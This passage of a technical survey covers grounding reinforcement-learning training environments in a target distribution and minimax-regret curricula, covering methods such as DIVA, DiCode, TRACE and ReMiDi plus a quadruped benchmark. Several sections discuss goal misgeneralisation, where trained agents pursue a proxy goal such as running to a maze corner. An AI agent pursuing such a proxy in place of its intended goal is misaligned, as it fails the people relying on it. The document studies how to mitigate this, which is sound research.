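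Suppose the team picks one policy out of 150, it fails in 5% of the sampled real environments, and δ is 0.01. The upper bound on its true failure rate is about 13% with a sample of 512 environments and about 59% with a sample of 50. A bound of 59% is nearly useless, so a small sample can't certify much even when the policy does well on it.

In experiments on drone navigation and mug grasping, Agarwal and colleagues guaranteed success in 80–95% of new environments. The guarantee holds even if the generator is poor, because C comes from the real environments. But new environments must come from the same distribution as the sample, so surveying only dry caves would invalidate the guarantee.

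Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, deal with this by preparing for distributions somewhat different from the sample. They also train an autoencoder on the given environments, together with a network that predicts from a latent code how badly the current policy will do. Starting from each given code z₀, they then look for a nearby code z that maximises

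predicted cost(z) − λ × distance(z, z₀)

A smaller λ allows larger departures from the sample. For a robot that grasps mugs, the search might produce mugs with smaller openings, which are harder to grasp but still look like mugs. Policies trained this way in simulation did better on a physical robot arm than policies trained with domain randomisation.

The designer has to choose λ without knowing how far deployment will differ from the sample. The method also extends only the kinds of variation that the autoencoder has learned. It can make a mug's opening smaller, but a sample of mugs gives it little information about how to make a saucepan.

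## How can a search for new levels be steered towards the target?

A team without target levels can still steer a search using other information about the target, such as measurements of typical levels or the agent's results in the target environment. The search can try any setting the simulator accepts, and the team uses that information to decide which levels to keep or what to generate next.

### Measurements instead of levels

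Costales and Nikolaidis designed their search method, DIVA, for a team that has only measurements of the target. Their example is a household robot that trains in simulation. Public data describe the dimensions and style of typical houses, but probably nobody has the simulator settings that would reproduce those houses.

In DIVA, a feature is a number that a program can compute from a level, such as a house's floor area. Features don't determine the level, since many different floor plans have an area of 90 square metres. Knowing features is therefore a weaker requirement than having levels. For the caves, it would be enough to know how far moss tends to grow from the exit in 100 real caves, without a map of any of them.

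### How DIVA searches

DIVA stores levels in an archive, which is a grid of cells. Each cell stands for one combination of feature values and holds at most one level. An archive for the caves might have the average distance from moss to the exit along one side and the average distance from lava to the exit along the other. The method works as follows:

1. Collect feature values from a small sample of the target (100 by default).
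2. Fit a normal and a uniform distribution to each feature, and keep whichever fits better.
3. Generate random levels, measure their features and put each level in its cell. At this stage, the grid is wide enough to cover both the random levels and the target's feature values.
4. Make random changes to stored levels and measure the results. A changed level enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant on a secondary score, which in two of the three test tasks simply favours newer levels.
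5. If random levels start far from the target, gradually restrict which levels can be changed, so that the search moves towards the target's feature values.
6. Shrink the grid to the target region and keep filling it.
7. Train the agent on levels from the archive, drawing from each cell in proportion to the estimated target distribution.

Unlike ACCEL, which keeps changed levels based on the agent's results, DIVA doesn't involve the agent until step 7. The final grid has no cell for a changed level whose features fall outside it.

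In GridNav, the navigation task with 24 genes for the goal's height, random settings almost never bring the sum of the genes to its maximum of 24, but small changes to existing levels can. Suppose the archive already holds a level with a sum of 23. DIVA changed each gene with a probability of 10%. If a changed gene is equally likely to take any of its three values, about one attempt in 150 turns that level into one with a sum of 24. The archive keeps the best levels found so far at every height, so the search can raise the sum one step at a time.

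The search needs such intermediate steps because it would do badly if a level had to change in many ways at once before any feature moved. Alchemy, the artificial chemistry game, was the hardest of the three tasks to search, and step 5 greatly sped up progress there.

### Results in three tasks

Costales and Nikolaidis compared DIVA with domain randomisation (DR), robust PLR and ACCEL. They gave robust PLR and ACCEL extra simulation to make up for DIVA's search.

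| Task | Main features | Levels DIVA generated while searching | Extra steps for each rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridNav | Goal's column and height | 4 million | 9.6 million | 2.4 |
| Alchemy | Variety of the stones' hidden states, and their distance from the best state | 2.75 million | 9.6 million | 3.5 |
| Racing | Total change of direction, and the track's average horizontal position | 10 million | 40 million | 4.0 |

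(The GridNav row uses the 100,000 search updates in the paper's table of settings. The main text gives 80,000, which would make the ratio 3.)

DIVA's agents earned significantly higher returns than the other methods' agents in all three tasks, with five runs per method. These agents play several episodes in each level and learn to adapt from one episode to the next, so the results reflect fast adaptation as well as generalisation.

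The ratios overstate the advantage of robust PLR and ACCEL because they count generating a level as one step, while both methods have to play a level to score it. In GridNav, the agent played 60 steps between updates. If scoring a level takes about that many steps, 9.6 million steps would cover only 160,000 levels, while DIVA examined 4 million. Much of DIVA's advantage may come from checking levels without playing them.

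DIVA also had information about the target that the other methods lacked. The comparison shows that this information is valuable, but it does not show how much the archive contributes. A version of ACCEL that discarded every level outside the target region would have helped to separate the two effects.

Costales and Nikolaidis measured how close the levels were to the target, as well as performance. In GridNav, they tracked how much of the range of goals the levels covered, and in Alchemy and Racing they compared the distributions of the levels' features with the target's. DIVA's levels were much closer to the target than random ones. In Alchemy, robust PLR and ACCEL trained on about as many different settings as DIVA, but the stones in their levels varied much less, so counting distinct settings would not have revealed the problem.

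In Alchemy, DIVA still beat its rivals with only five feature samples from the target, although its estimates of the target were less accurate. This is plausible because a normal distribution has only two numbers to estimate, whereas a generative model has to learn far more from its examples. With five samples, the standard error of a feature's average is about 45% of its standard deviation, compared with 10% for 100 samples.

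### What the features leave out

A person has to choose the features, which Costales and Nikolaidis did partly by trial and error. For Racing, they defined 14 candidates, tried several combinations and looked at the resulting tracks. Total change of direction proved the most useful, because the random tracks had too few bends.

One of the less successful combinations produced less varied tracks, and agents trained on them did worse. When the researchers used robust PLR to choose among tracks from that archive, the agents did as well as those trained on the better archive. Robust PLR did not significantly improve results with the better archive. In these preliminary experiments, selecting levels by the agent's results made up for imperfect features, provided the candidate levels were already roughly right.

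Levels can match the target on a chosen feature and still differ from it in other ways. When Costales and Nikolaidis tested their Racing agents on 20 Formula 1 tracks, DIVA's agents completed more of the tracks than agents trained directly on the target distribution. Their explanation is that a track can reach the same total change of direction through many gentle bends or a few sharp ones. Sharp bends require fewer changes to a random track, so the search probably found those first. They were good practice for Formula 1 circuits only by chance, because the search would have produced them even if they had been harmful.

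Treating features as independent can also lose information about how they are related. For example, half of the target houses might be small with three rooms and the other half large with nine. If a program draws size and number of rooms separately, half of the houses it asks for will be small with nine rooms or large with three. Each feature has the right distribution, but the total variation distance between the joint distribution and the target is 0.5.

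The caves would have a similar problem. An archive based on the distances from moss and lava to the exit would restore the pattern that the agent needs to learn, but it would not create corridors. The search starts from random caves, which are mostly open rooms, and neither feature steers it towards corridors. The team could add a feature for the layout, but with 100 divisions per feature, each addition makes the archive 100 times larger. Two features give 10,000 cells, and four give 100 million.

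### Language models that choose settings or write levels

A team can measure the agent's performance in the target environment and ask a language model to generate suitable training levels. *EnvGen* (Zala, Cho et al., 2024) did this for Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements. GPT-4 filled in a template of game settings, such as the terrain and the agent's starting items. The agent trained in the resulting levels, then for just as long in the original game to limit overfitting to the generated levels. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the agent's success rate on each achievement in the original game, and GPT-4 wrote new settings.

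After four such cycles, the agent trained for another million steps in the original game, so about three quarters of its training was there. It scored 32.2 on the game's 100-point scale, compared with 26.4 for the same agent trained only in the original game for just as long. The generated levels therefore helped, but Zala and colleagues did not measure how closely those levels resembled the original.

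*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* gives the language model more freedom. In its method, DiCode, the model writes Python programs for Craftax, a larger relative of Crafter. A program can change the world, the rules (such as how much damage enemies do) and the goal. DiCode repeats the following cycle:

1. Choose an existing level that the agent solves often but hasn't mastered, favouring success rates near 50%.
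2. Give the language model a description of that level, the agent's results there and its success rate on each achievement in the full game.
3. Have the model describe a new level and then write the code for it.
4. Run the code briefly and discard it if it fails. About 60% of programs pass.
5. Train the agent on a mixture of the full game, new levels and older levels.

The full game, which is the target, receives 20% of the simulation budget in every update. When new levels are ready, they receive 53% and older levels receive 27%. Otherwise, older levels receive 80%.

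In one generated level, the agent starts with the iron and coal it needs for armour, near a crafting table and a furnace, and must make the armour and enter the dungeon. Once the agent could do this, the model wrote a harder version in which the agent had to find the materials and build the equipment itself. The model is instructed to use the agent's results in the full game to decide which skills matter. If the agent performs a skill well there but poorly in a generated level, the model is supposed to attribute the poor performance to the level's design.

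The researchers tested the agents on 1,024 unseen worlds from the full game. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Training | Mean return |
|---|---|
| DiCode | 48.55 ± 0.49 |
| DiCode, but the model chooses only goals | 42.82 ± 0.39 |
| Full game only | 41.59 |
| DiCode, but the model sees neither results nor earlier levels | 41.12 ± 0.77 |

DiCode's agent spent 80% of its practice on other levels, yet it did better than an agent trained only on the full game, which had no shift. Most of the gain disappeared when the model could choose goals but couldn't change the worlds or rules. The useful levels were therefore those that differed from the target, for instance by giving the agent equipment it would normally have to earn.

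Feedback seems to have made these departures useful. Without it, DiCode was no better than training on the full game. But this version also hid the earlier levels from the model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of target feedback alone.

However, on the same hardware, a DiCode run took about 32 hours, compared with 9 for training on the full game. Compiling the new programs took nearly half of the DiCode run's time.

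### How much protection does a reserved share give?

According to *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, the 20% share is meant to prevent distributional shift. The experiments measure only performance in the full game, not how much the training levels differ from it. They also never vary the share, so they don't show whether 20% is too little or more than necessary.

Some protection follows from arithmetic. If a fraction s of training comes from the target distribution, then every target level satisfies

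P_Λ(x) ≥ s p(x), so p(x) / P_Λ(x) ≤ 1/s

With a reserved share of s = 0.2, every kind of target level is at least one-fifth as common in training as at deployment. A type of cave that makes up 10% of deployment levels would make up at least 2% of training levels, instead of the 0.1% in the earlier example. The reserved share therefore guarantees shared support and keeps importance weights at or below 5.

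Reserving 20% of training for the target gives much less protection against off-target levels, which can still make up the other 80%. In the fruit task, the agent should switch to the apple if a curriculum raises the share of levels where the apple is right from 70% to above about 77%. With 20% of training reserved for the target, the agent still switches if the apple is right in more than 79% of the generated levels. To prevent the switch even when the apple is right in every generated level, the team would have to reserve about 77% of training for the target.

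In Craftax, practising on levels that aren't tailored to the agent's progress seems to do little harm. The version of DiCode without feedback spent 80% of its practice on levels written without knowledge of that progress, and it performed about as well as training on the full game alone did. DiCode's agents also observe which achievements count as the current level's goal, which may let them recognise the full game and behave differently there.

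### A model that designs its own next training environment

In EnvGen and DiCode, a large language model designs levels for a separate, smaller agent. *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one model that both designs levels and trains on them. It trains Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to plan routes for several characters on a grid. The characters must reach their goals without colliding or falling into holes, and sometimes one has to wait for another to pass.

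After each round of training, the model reads a breakdown of its failures and sets three numbers for each map size from 3×3 to 10×10:

- the share of the next round's 4,000 training problems that use this size
- the hole ratio, which is the fraction of cells that are holes
- the wait ratio, which is the fraction of problems where someone has to wait to avoid a conflict

A program then generates the problems. The model can't write individual levels or change the rules, so it has far less freedom than in DiCode. All training problems have two characters, while the test problems have three, four or five. The table shows how often the model's plans were valid.

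| Who chose the training settings | 3 characters | 4 characters | 5 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random settings, fixed throughout) | 40.4% | 26.7% | 15.1% |
| The untrained model | 45.2% | 27.6% | 16.0% |
| The model in training | 51.7% | 33.1% | 18.7% |
| The model in training, also given full details of the training algorithm | 38.8% | 24.8% | 14.2% |

The model in training made better choices than the untrained one. Chen and colleagues suggest that training made it better at diagnosing its own weaknesses. But when they added technical details to its instructions, the results fell below those of the fixed random settings, even though the model still received the feedback about failures. The benefit of that feedback therefore depends heavily on what else the model is given.

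With 1,200 test problems, the gain of 11 points for three characters is too large to be chance variation in the problems. The tables don't show how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the training. The researchers also chose the final set of instructions from six after comparing results on the same test problems, which probably makes the chosen set look somewhat better than it is.

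Chen and colleagues measured performance but not closeness to the target, and the model's successful choices did not match the proportions of the test. It gave the largest maps 5% of training and later 3%, although they made up 12.5% of the three-character test. Its success rate on these maps was still 32%, compared with 19% under the fixed settings. The researchers suggest that the model learned more from problems just within its reach than from problems it almost always failed.

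### Blind spots in the feedback

Feedback can correct only the failures it reveals. Chen and colleagues used a fixed validation set of two-character problems, so the model got no feedback on how its choices affected problems with three or more characters. Two-character practice happened to carry over to these larger problems, but if some settings had improved two-character planning while harming the rest, the feedback would have steered the model towards them.

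*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) trained language models for tasks such as customer service. A second model compares successful and failed attempts in the target environment, lists the abilities that seem to be missing, and writes a training environment for each. The new environments keep the target's tools and data formats, so training and target can't differ in those respects. On a customer-service benchmark, the method raised the success rate by 15.3 points to 48.2%.

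TRACE acts on a missing ability only if it accounts for at least 10% of failures and is missing at least 20 percentage points more often in failures than in successes. These thresholds filter out noise, but they also exclude rare problems. For example, if flooded caves made up 2% of a target and the agent failed in all of them but in only 25% of other levels, they would cause about 8% of failures, and a rule like TRACE's would exclude them. Kang and colleagues also report only performance, not how closely the generated tasks match the real ones.

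Training environments can also look more varied than they are. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) observes that researchers usually judge the diversity of training environments for language-model agents by surface properties, such as task descriptions or kinds of tools. These properties may not reflect the abilities that a model learns. For example, a thousand customer-service tasks with different names and products could all require the same three steps.

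A team can reduce these blind spots by keeping some measurements out of the search and using them only as a check. In Racing, the search used four of the 14 features that Costales and Nikolaidis had defined, so the other ten could reveal changes that the search was not controlling. Measuring directly how sharp the bends were, for example, would have tested the explanation for the Formula 1 result. Such checks still depend on somebody thinking of the right feature to measure.

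## Does training for the worst case make the target distribution unimportant?

Every method of grounding so far needs some information about the target, whether a distribution, a sample or a few measurements. Training for the worst case seems to remove that need. If an agent does nearly as well as possible in every level the simulator can build, it also does so in the target levels, even if nobody knows which ones they are.

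The argument is short. Suppose a policy's regret is at most 0.05 in every level, and take any target distribution p(x).

1. Someone who knew the level before each episode, and could pick the best policy for it, would average Σ p(x) max V_x(π′). The low-regret policy averages at least that minus 0.05.
2. No single policy can average more than this well-informed person. The low-regret policy is therefore within 0.05 of the best average that any policy could get.

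The 0.05 doesn't depend on p(x), so the guarantee holds even if the target distribution is unmeasured or changes after deployment.

A minimax regret policy keeps its highest regret in any level as low as possible. Dennis and colleagues took this rule from decision theory, where Savage proposed it for choices without known probabilities. They also link domain randomisation (DR) to an older rule, Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely. They link training on the levels where the agent earns least to another older rule, Wald's maximin principle.

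The three rules can disagree. Suppose the best possible return is 1 in every solvable cave. A fast policy earns 1 in 90% of these caves but gets stuck and earns 0 in the rest, while a careful policy earns 0.6 in all of them. The simulator also builds some sealed caves, where every policy earns 0. Averaging over the solvable caves favors the fast policy, 0.9 to 0.6. Maximin ranks the two equally because both earn 0 in a sealed cave. Minimax regret favors the careful policy because its maximum regret is 0.4, compared with 1 for the fast policy.

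Dennis and colleagues prove a general version of this. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimax regret chooses a policy that does so too, provided that the returns for success differ from one another by less than the gap between success and failure, and so do the returns for failure.

### Pursuing the wrong goal

The best recent argument for worst-case training concerns goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. During training, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so a mouse that runs to that corner does well. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, which leads to the same behaviour as the true goal in most training levels.

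Their analysis scales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and divides levels into two kinds. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels.

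Training never finds the exact optimum, so let ε be the shortfall that it tolerates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two results:

- If α ≤ ε, some policy pursues the proxy in every level, comes within ε of the best average return in training, and still loses more than βC at deployment.
- If the agent can observe the level, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum loses at most ε at deployment, whatever the deployment distribution.

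The first result holds because a proxy policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss is at most α. For the second, an agent that sees the level can in principle act perfectly in each one, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero, and the result follows from the opening argument.

Take α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, and suppose that β = 0.9 and C = 0.8.

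| | Policy that pursues the proxy | Near-minimax-regret policy |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in training | At most 0.01 | At most 0.02 |
| Worst-case regret | More than 0.8 | At most 0.02 |
| Loss at deployment | More than 0.72 | At most 0.02 |

The proxy policy is good enough by average training return, but its worst-case regret is over 40 times the tolerance. The earlier limit on the loss, 2R × TV, is uninformative here because the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.89, which makes the limit larger than the whole range of returns.

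The first result shows only that a bad policy can qualify as near-optimal. Whether training would find that policy, rather than one that goes to the cheese, depends on the learner and has to be tested by experiment.

### Mice, dishes and keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three gridworlds. In the first, the cheese is in the corner in most training levels and elsewhere in the rest. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish instead of in the corner. In the third, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful, but the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

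The experiments compared DR with robust PLR and ACCEL, which use replay and editing to search for high-regret levels. DR drew its levels from the training distribution with a fixed α. The other two started from the same distribution but could then favour levels with high estimated regret. The experiments used α values from 0.001% to 10%, plus 0% and 100% for comparison.

In the corner maze, DR produced mice that ran to the corner until about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. Robust PLR and ACCEL both produced mice that went to the cheese when only 1% of levels did (α = 1%), and some versions still did so at lower values. The training data showed that this was because the adversary (the part of the method that picks the levels) selected distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the original distribution. This deliberate shift away from the original distribution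 gave the mice more practice on the levels that mattered at deployment.

DR needed about 10% with the keys and chests as well, but only 1% with the dish. The strongest combination was ACCEL with exact regret, which the researchers computed by solving each maze with a graph algorithm. It avoided the proxy in all three gridworlds at every positive α they tried.

Robust PLR and ACCEL are also the two methods that did badly in the caves. One difference is that the mouse sees the whole maze, including the cheese, while the cave agent can't see the exit and has to guess where it is. Going to the cheese is the best policy in every level, so extra practice in unusual levels can't teach the mouse anything false.

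The experiments also depend on the reward being correct in rare levels. The cheese earned a reward wherever it was, so practice in unusual mazes corrected the mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that real reward functions may be wrong in such rare cases, and more practice there would then reinforce the wrong goal.

### When the agent can't see the level

The opening argument still holds if the agent can't observe the level, but it may promise very little. When two levels look alike and call for different actions, every policy has some regret in at least one of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the smallest average regret that any policy can achieve under a distribution its irreducible regret. A policy's loss under the target is then

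loss = average regret under the target − irreducible regret under the target

Their third theorem follows from this. A policy within ε of the lowest worst-case regret loses at most ε + g at deployment, where g is the lowest possible worst-case regret minus the target's irreducible regret. g is zero if the agent sees the level and can be large otherwise.

The earlier example of the fork in the cave shows what g means. The agent earned 0.9 if it tried the correct side first and 0.6 if it had to turn back, and the exit was on the moss side in 80% of target caves. Suppose the agent tries the moss side first with probability q. Its regret is 0.3(1 − q) when the exit is on the moss side and 0.3q when it is on the lava side. The worst-case regret, which is the larger of the two, is lowest at q = ½.

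| Policy at the fork | Worst-case regret | Average return in target caves |
|---|---|---|
| Moss side first | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Either side at random | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The minimax regret policy ignores the moss. The irreducible regret in target caves is 0.9 − 0.84 = 0.06, so g is 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09, which is exactly what the policy loses. The best policy for the target has twice the worst-case regret of the minimax regret policy.

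Restricting the adversary to target caves wouldn't change this. The exit is on the lava side in 20% of them, and the adversary can choose those. Moss is a useful clue because of how often it marks the exit, but a worst-case objective ignores frequencies. The team would need to know p(x) or have a fair sample from it, because the set of target levels doesn't show how often each level occurs.

The reward lost by ignoring level frequencies depends on the target distribution. In the fruit task, the apple is worth 3 and the banana 10. The minimax regret policy eats the apple with probability 3/13 and has a regret of about 2.3 whichever fruit is right. If the apple is right 70% of the time, this policy averages 2.79, only slightly less than the 3.0 from always eating the banana. If the apple is right 10% of the time, the policy averages 7.0, while always eating the banana averages 9.0.

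The third theorem covers any restriction on the available policies, so a small network can cause the same problem even when the agent sees the level. In the earlier example, the network could hold only one search rule. Rule A earned 0.9 in small caves and 0.3 in large ones, while rule B earned 0.6 in both. Each rule has a regret of 0.3 in one kind of cave, so tossing a coin between them at the start of each episode gives the lowest worst-case regret. If nine caves in ten are small, the coin toss earns 0.72 on average, compared with 0.84 for rule A.

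### Practice that can't reduce regret

Hidden information can also spoil the curriculum. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator that builds ordinary mazes and T-mazes. A T-maze has a fork with the goal on one side, and the agent can't tell which. The agent gets a reward of 1 for choosing the correct side and −1 for the wrong one, so guessing averages 0 and leaves a regret of 1. The reward in an ordinary maze is at most 0.9, so even an agent that never solves one has a regret of at most 0.9.

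An adversary that maximises regret therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, although the agent has nothing more to learn from them. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. By the minimax standard, an agent that guesses in T-mazes is equally good whether it solves or fails every other maze. When Beukman and colleagues ran robust PLR with exact regret scores, the agents trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on a standard set of held-out mazes.

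They found a starker result in a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. In some levels the agent sees which lever is correct, and the reward is 1 for that lever and −1 for any other. In other levels the answer is hidden and both rewards are ten times as large. Guessing in a hidden level earns about −9.7 on average. The best possible reward is 10, so the regret is about 19.7, while the worst possible regret in a visible level is 2. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on hidden levels, where no agent can average more than one success in 64, and its agents failed to pull the correct lever even when they could see it.

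Beukman and colleagues propose a refinement, ReMiDi, that works in rounds:

1. Train on the highest-regret levels as usual.
2. Set aside any level that the agent can't distinguish from those it has already trained on.
3. Find the highest-regret levels among the rest, and train only on the parts of episodes that could not have occurred in earlier rounds.
4. Repeat, in practice for a small number of rounds.

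The worst-case guarantee still holds because the agent's behaviour in the first set of levels stays fixed. Agents trained with ReMiDi pulled the correct lever whenever they could see it. In a simulated running task with a similar trap, a two-legged "half-cheetah" averaged 321 with ReMiDi and −19 with robust PLR.

However, ReMiDi would probably not restore the agent's use of the moss clue. It improves behaviour only in situations the agent can distinguish from the worst levels, and the fork looks the same in those levels as in the others. The agent would learn to walk straight to an exit it could see, but would still guess at the fork.

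Stagnation can also undermine SAMPLR. Its guarantee requires the training and target distributions to share support, but Beukman and colleagues point out that an adversary can put all its weight on levels with irreducible regret.

They built their tasks to show the problem and acknowledge that it has not been serious in many earlier benchmarks. In some, one policy can do well on every level. In others, inaccurate regret scores may have kept the adversary from settling on levels where the agent can't reduce its regret, so better scores could make stagnation more common. Exact regret worked best in the cheese mazes, but the agent could remove its regret there with practice.

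### Finding the worst levels

So far the adversary has always chosen the worst levels. In practice it has to search for them, and the guarantee weakens by the gap between the true maximum regret and the average regret of the levels it chooses. If that gap is 0.5, a guarantee of 0.02 becomes 0.52.

A method can fall short by never proposing the right levels. In the mouse experiments, robust PLR could replay only levels it had already drawn, so it did worse as distinguishing levels became rarer. ACCEL had the same limit at α = 0 when its edits never turned one kind of level into the other. When its edits could move the cheese out of the corner, ACCEL avoided the proxy even though the original distribution contained no such level. The levels a method can reach therefore matter as much as its objective, and the designer determines which levels those are.

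Training for the worst case can also fail when the regret is misjudged. Without a solver, Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated regret as the best return so far in a level minus the agent's latest average return there. This worked in most cases but failed with the keys and chests. A mouse is unlikely to earn a high return by luck in a level with few chests, so the best return so far stayed low, which kept the estimate low too. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than DR. ACCEL can change levels more freely than robust PLR, which seems to have been a disadvantage here because it followed the wrong scores further.

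Randomness can instead make the estimated regret too high. If a level gives a return of 1 or 0 by coin toss, whatever the agent does, the best return is 1 and the average is 0.5, so the estimated regret is 0.5, but the true regret is zero. Samvelyan lists this overemphasis on randomness among the ways that misestimating regret distorts level generation, and calls the problem a fundamental challenge for UED.

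Mead and colleagues offer a more careful estimate of regret for levels without chance events. If the reward so far in an episode plus the value of the current position exceeds the value at the start, the agent could repeat those actions and do better than its current policy does on average. The amount of the excess is a lower bound on the agent's regret. But the calculation requires the true values, and the agent has only estimates.

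### A memorised policy also has zero regret

*Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, the informal account of the cave research, raises a different objection. Training in finite time can only use a finite set of levels. An agent that has memorised the best route through each of them has zero regret on all of them, so it is a minimax regret policy for that set, even if it does badly on other levels.

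The account illustrates this with three small mazes in which blue tiles lead to the goal. One maze also has a shortcut that avoids the blue tiles. Suppose the shortcut earns 0.95 and the blue route 0.90. A policy that follows blue tiles has a regret of 0.05 in that maze, while a policy that memorises the best route through each maze has none. The memorising policy is therefore better by the worst-case standard. But in a fourth maze that looks the same as the shortcut maze at the start but has no shortcut, the memorised route fails, while the blue tiles still lead to the goal.

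This objection is sound when the training set is fixed and the guarantee is applied to unseen levels, but it is weaker against a method that keeps proposing new levels. Adding the fourth maze gives the memorising policy a regret of 0.90 and reverses the preference, and a generator that can make unlimited mazes should produce many like it.

Garcin and colleagues also dispute the usual explanation for why replay methods generalise. Researchers had credited a bias towards minimax regret policies, but these methods use value errors as scores, and the link between value errors and regret doesn't hold formally. If Garcin and colleagues are right that replay helps by making memorisation harder, its success on new levels is not evidence for the worst-case guarantee.

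### Four-legged robots on rough ground

A large benchmark from October 2026 shows that much can depend on whether the agent learns at all. Gilewicz and colleagues trained five simulated four-legged robots with 14 curricula, five times each, or 350 runs in total. A level is a patch of terrain with eight parameters, such as slope, stair height and gap width. The researchers lower a level's difficulty by shrinking its features towards flat ground. An uphill slope can reach 18 degrees at full difficulty, 4.5 degrees at a difficulty of 0.25, and 1.8 degrees at 0.1. A robot succeeds if it travels a set distance without falling.

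Two of the curricula draw terrain at random and differ only in its difficulty. One uses the full range and the other shrinks every level to 0.1. The table shows success rates on moderate levels (0.25) and on full-range levels.

| Robot | Moderate levels, after full-range training | Moderate levels, after easy training | Full-range levels, after full-range training | Full-range levels, after easy training |
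|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 | 34.9% | 61.6% | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| Barkour | 20.9% | 59.5% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Go2 | 20.0% | 33.2% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| W01-TEK | 84.5% | 90.2% | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| Spot | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Relevance could explain the results on moderate levels, because a difficulty of 0.1 is closer to 0.25 than most full-range terrain is. It can't explain the results on full-range levels, where full-range training involves no shift. Go1 still did much better there after easy training than after full-range training, by more than eleven standard errors. Barkour's gap is also clear, but the other three differences are small enough to be chance.

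The best policy for full-range terrain by definition does at least as well there as a policy from easy training, but full-range training didn't find it. The training reward isn't quite the same as the success rate, but that seems unlikely to account for a threefold difference. Go1 had learned to walk, since it succeeded on flat ground nearly as often after full-range training as after easy training. A likely explanation is that most full-range terrain was too hard for it to learn much more from, since even with the best curriculum it succeeded on only 19% of that terrain.

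Ease of learning doesn't explain all the results. Gilewicz and colleagues also tested the robots on stairs, trenches, waves and other structured terrain that no curriculum used. One curriculum, common in robotics, gives a robot harder versions of its terrain after it succeeds and easier ones after it struggles. On moderate random levels, Go1 robots trained this way did about as well as those given easy training (62.3% against 61.6%), but on the structured terrain they did clearly better (45.8% against 38.6%). On Barkour, easy training scored 59.5% on moderate levels and 28.3% on the structured terrain. A replay method that picks full-range levels the robot solves about half the time did worse on moderate levels (31.1%) but better on the structured terrain (45.2%).

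So a robot seems to need levels easy enough to learn from and, for harder terrain, some practice on similar terrain. A curriculum that gets harder provides both.

On the three robots mentioned earlier (Go1, Go2 and Barkour), the best curriculum for random terrain wasn't the best for the structured terrain. However, on each of them at least one curriculum was statistically indistinguishable from the best on both tests.

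The benchmark gives little support to worst-case training as currently practised. PAIRED, which rewards its generator for regret, solved 28.9% of moderate levels on Go1, less than full-range training. Robust PLR solved 45.9%, more than full-range training but less than training on easy levels. These results don't contradict the theorems, which assume that the learner comes close to the optimum. The learner often didn't in this benchmark, and ε may have mattered more than the adversary's choice of levels.

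Average and worst-case performance also showed little sign of conflicting. On every robot except Spot, the curricula that did best on the hardest quarter of the moderate levels were also among the best on average. One would expect this if much the same way of walking works on all these terrains.

### When each view holds

Worst-case training makes the frequency of each level in the target distribution unimportant if the agent can see whatever determines the right action, its network can represent a policy that does well in every level, and training gets close to that policy. The cheese mazes met these conditions well enough. Even then, a team still has to make sure that the simulator can build the target levels and rewards the right behaviour in them.

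Training for the worst case may even be the only option if deployment could bring any mix of levels, because the agent then needs low regret on all of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, when the agent observes the level, a policy is within ε of optimal under every possible distribution only if its worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum. A team with one particular target needs much less, and if training time is short, training on levels the agent will never meet leaves less time for the levels it will.

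The target distribution matters when the agent has to act on a clue that is only usually right. Even a perfect learner and a perfect adversary would produce an agent that ignores the clue, so better regret estimates wouldn't help. If the learner is far from its optimum, neither the worst case nor the target distribution is much of a guide to which levels to use, and easy levels may be better than the worst or most realistic ones.

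Many applications have both visible and hidden parameters. In these, a team can train for the worst case over the visible parameters and ground the hidden ones, roughly as naive grounding and SAMPLR do.
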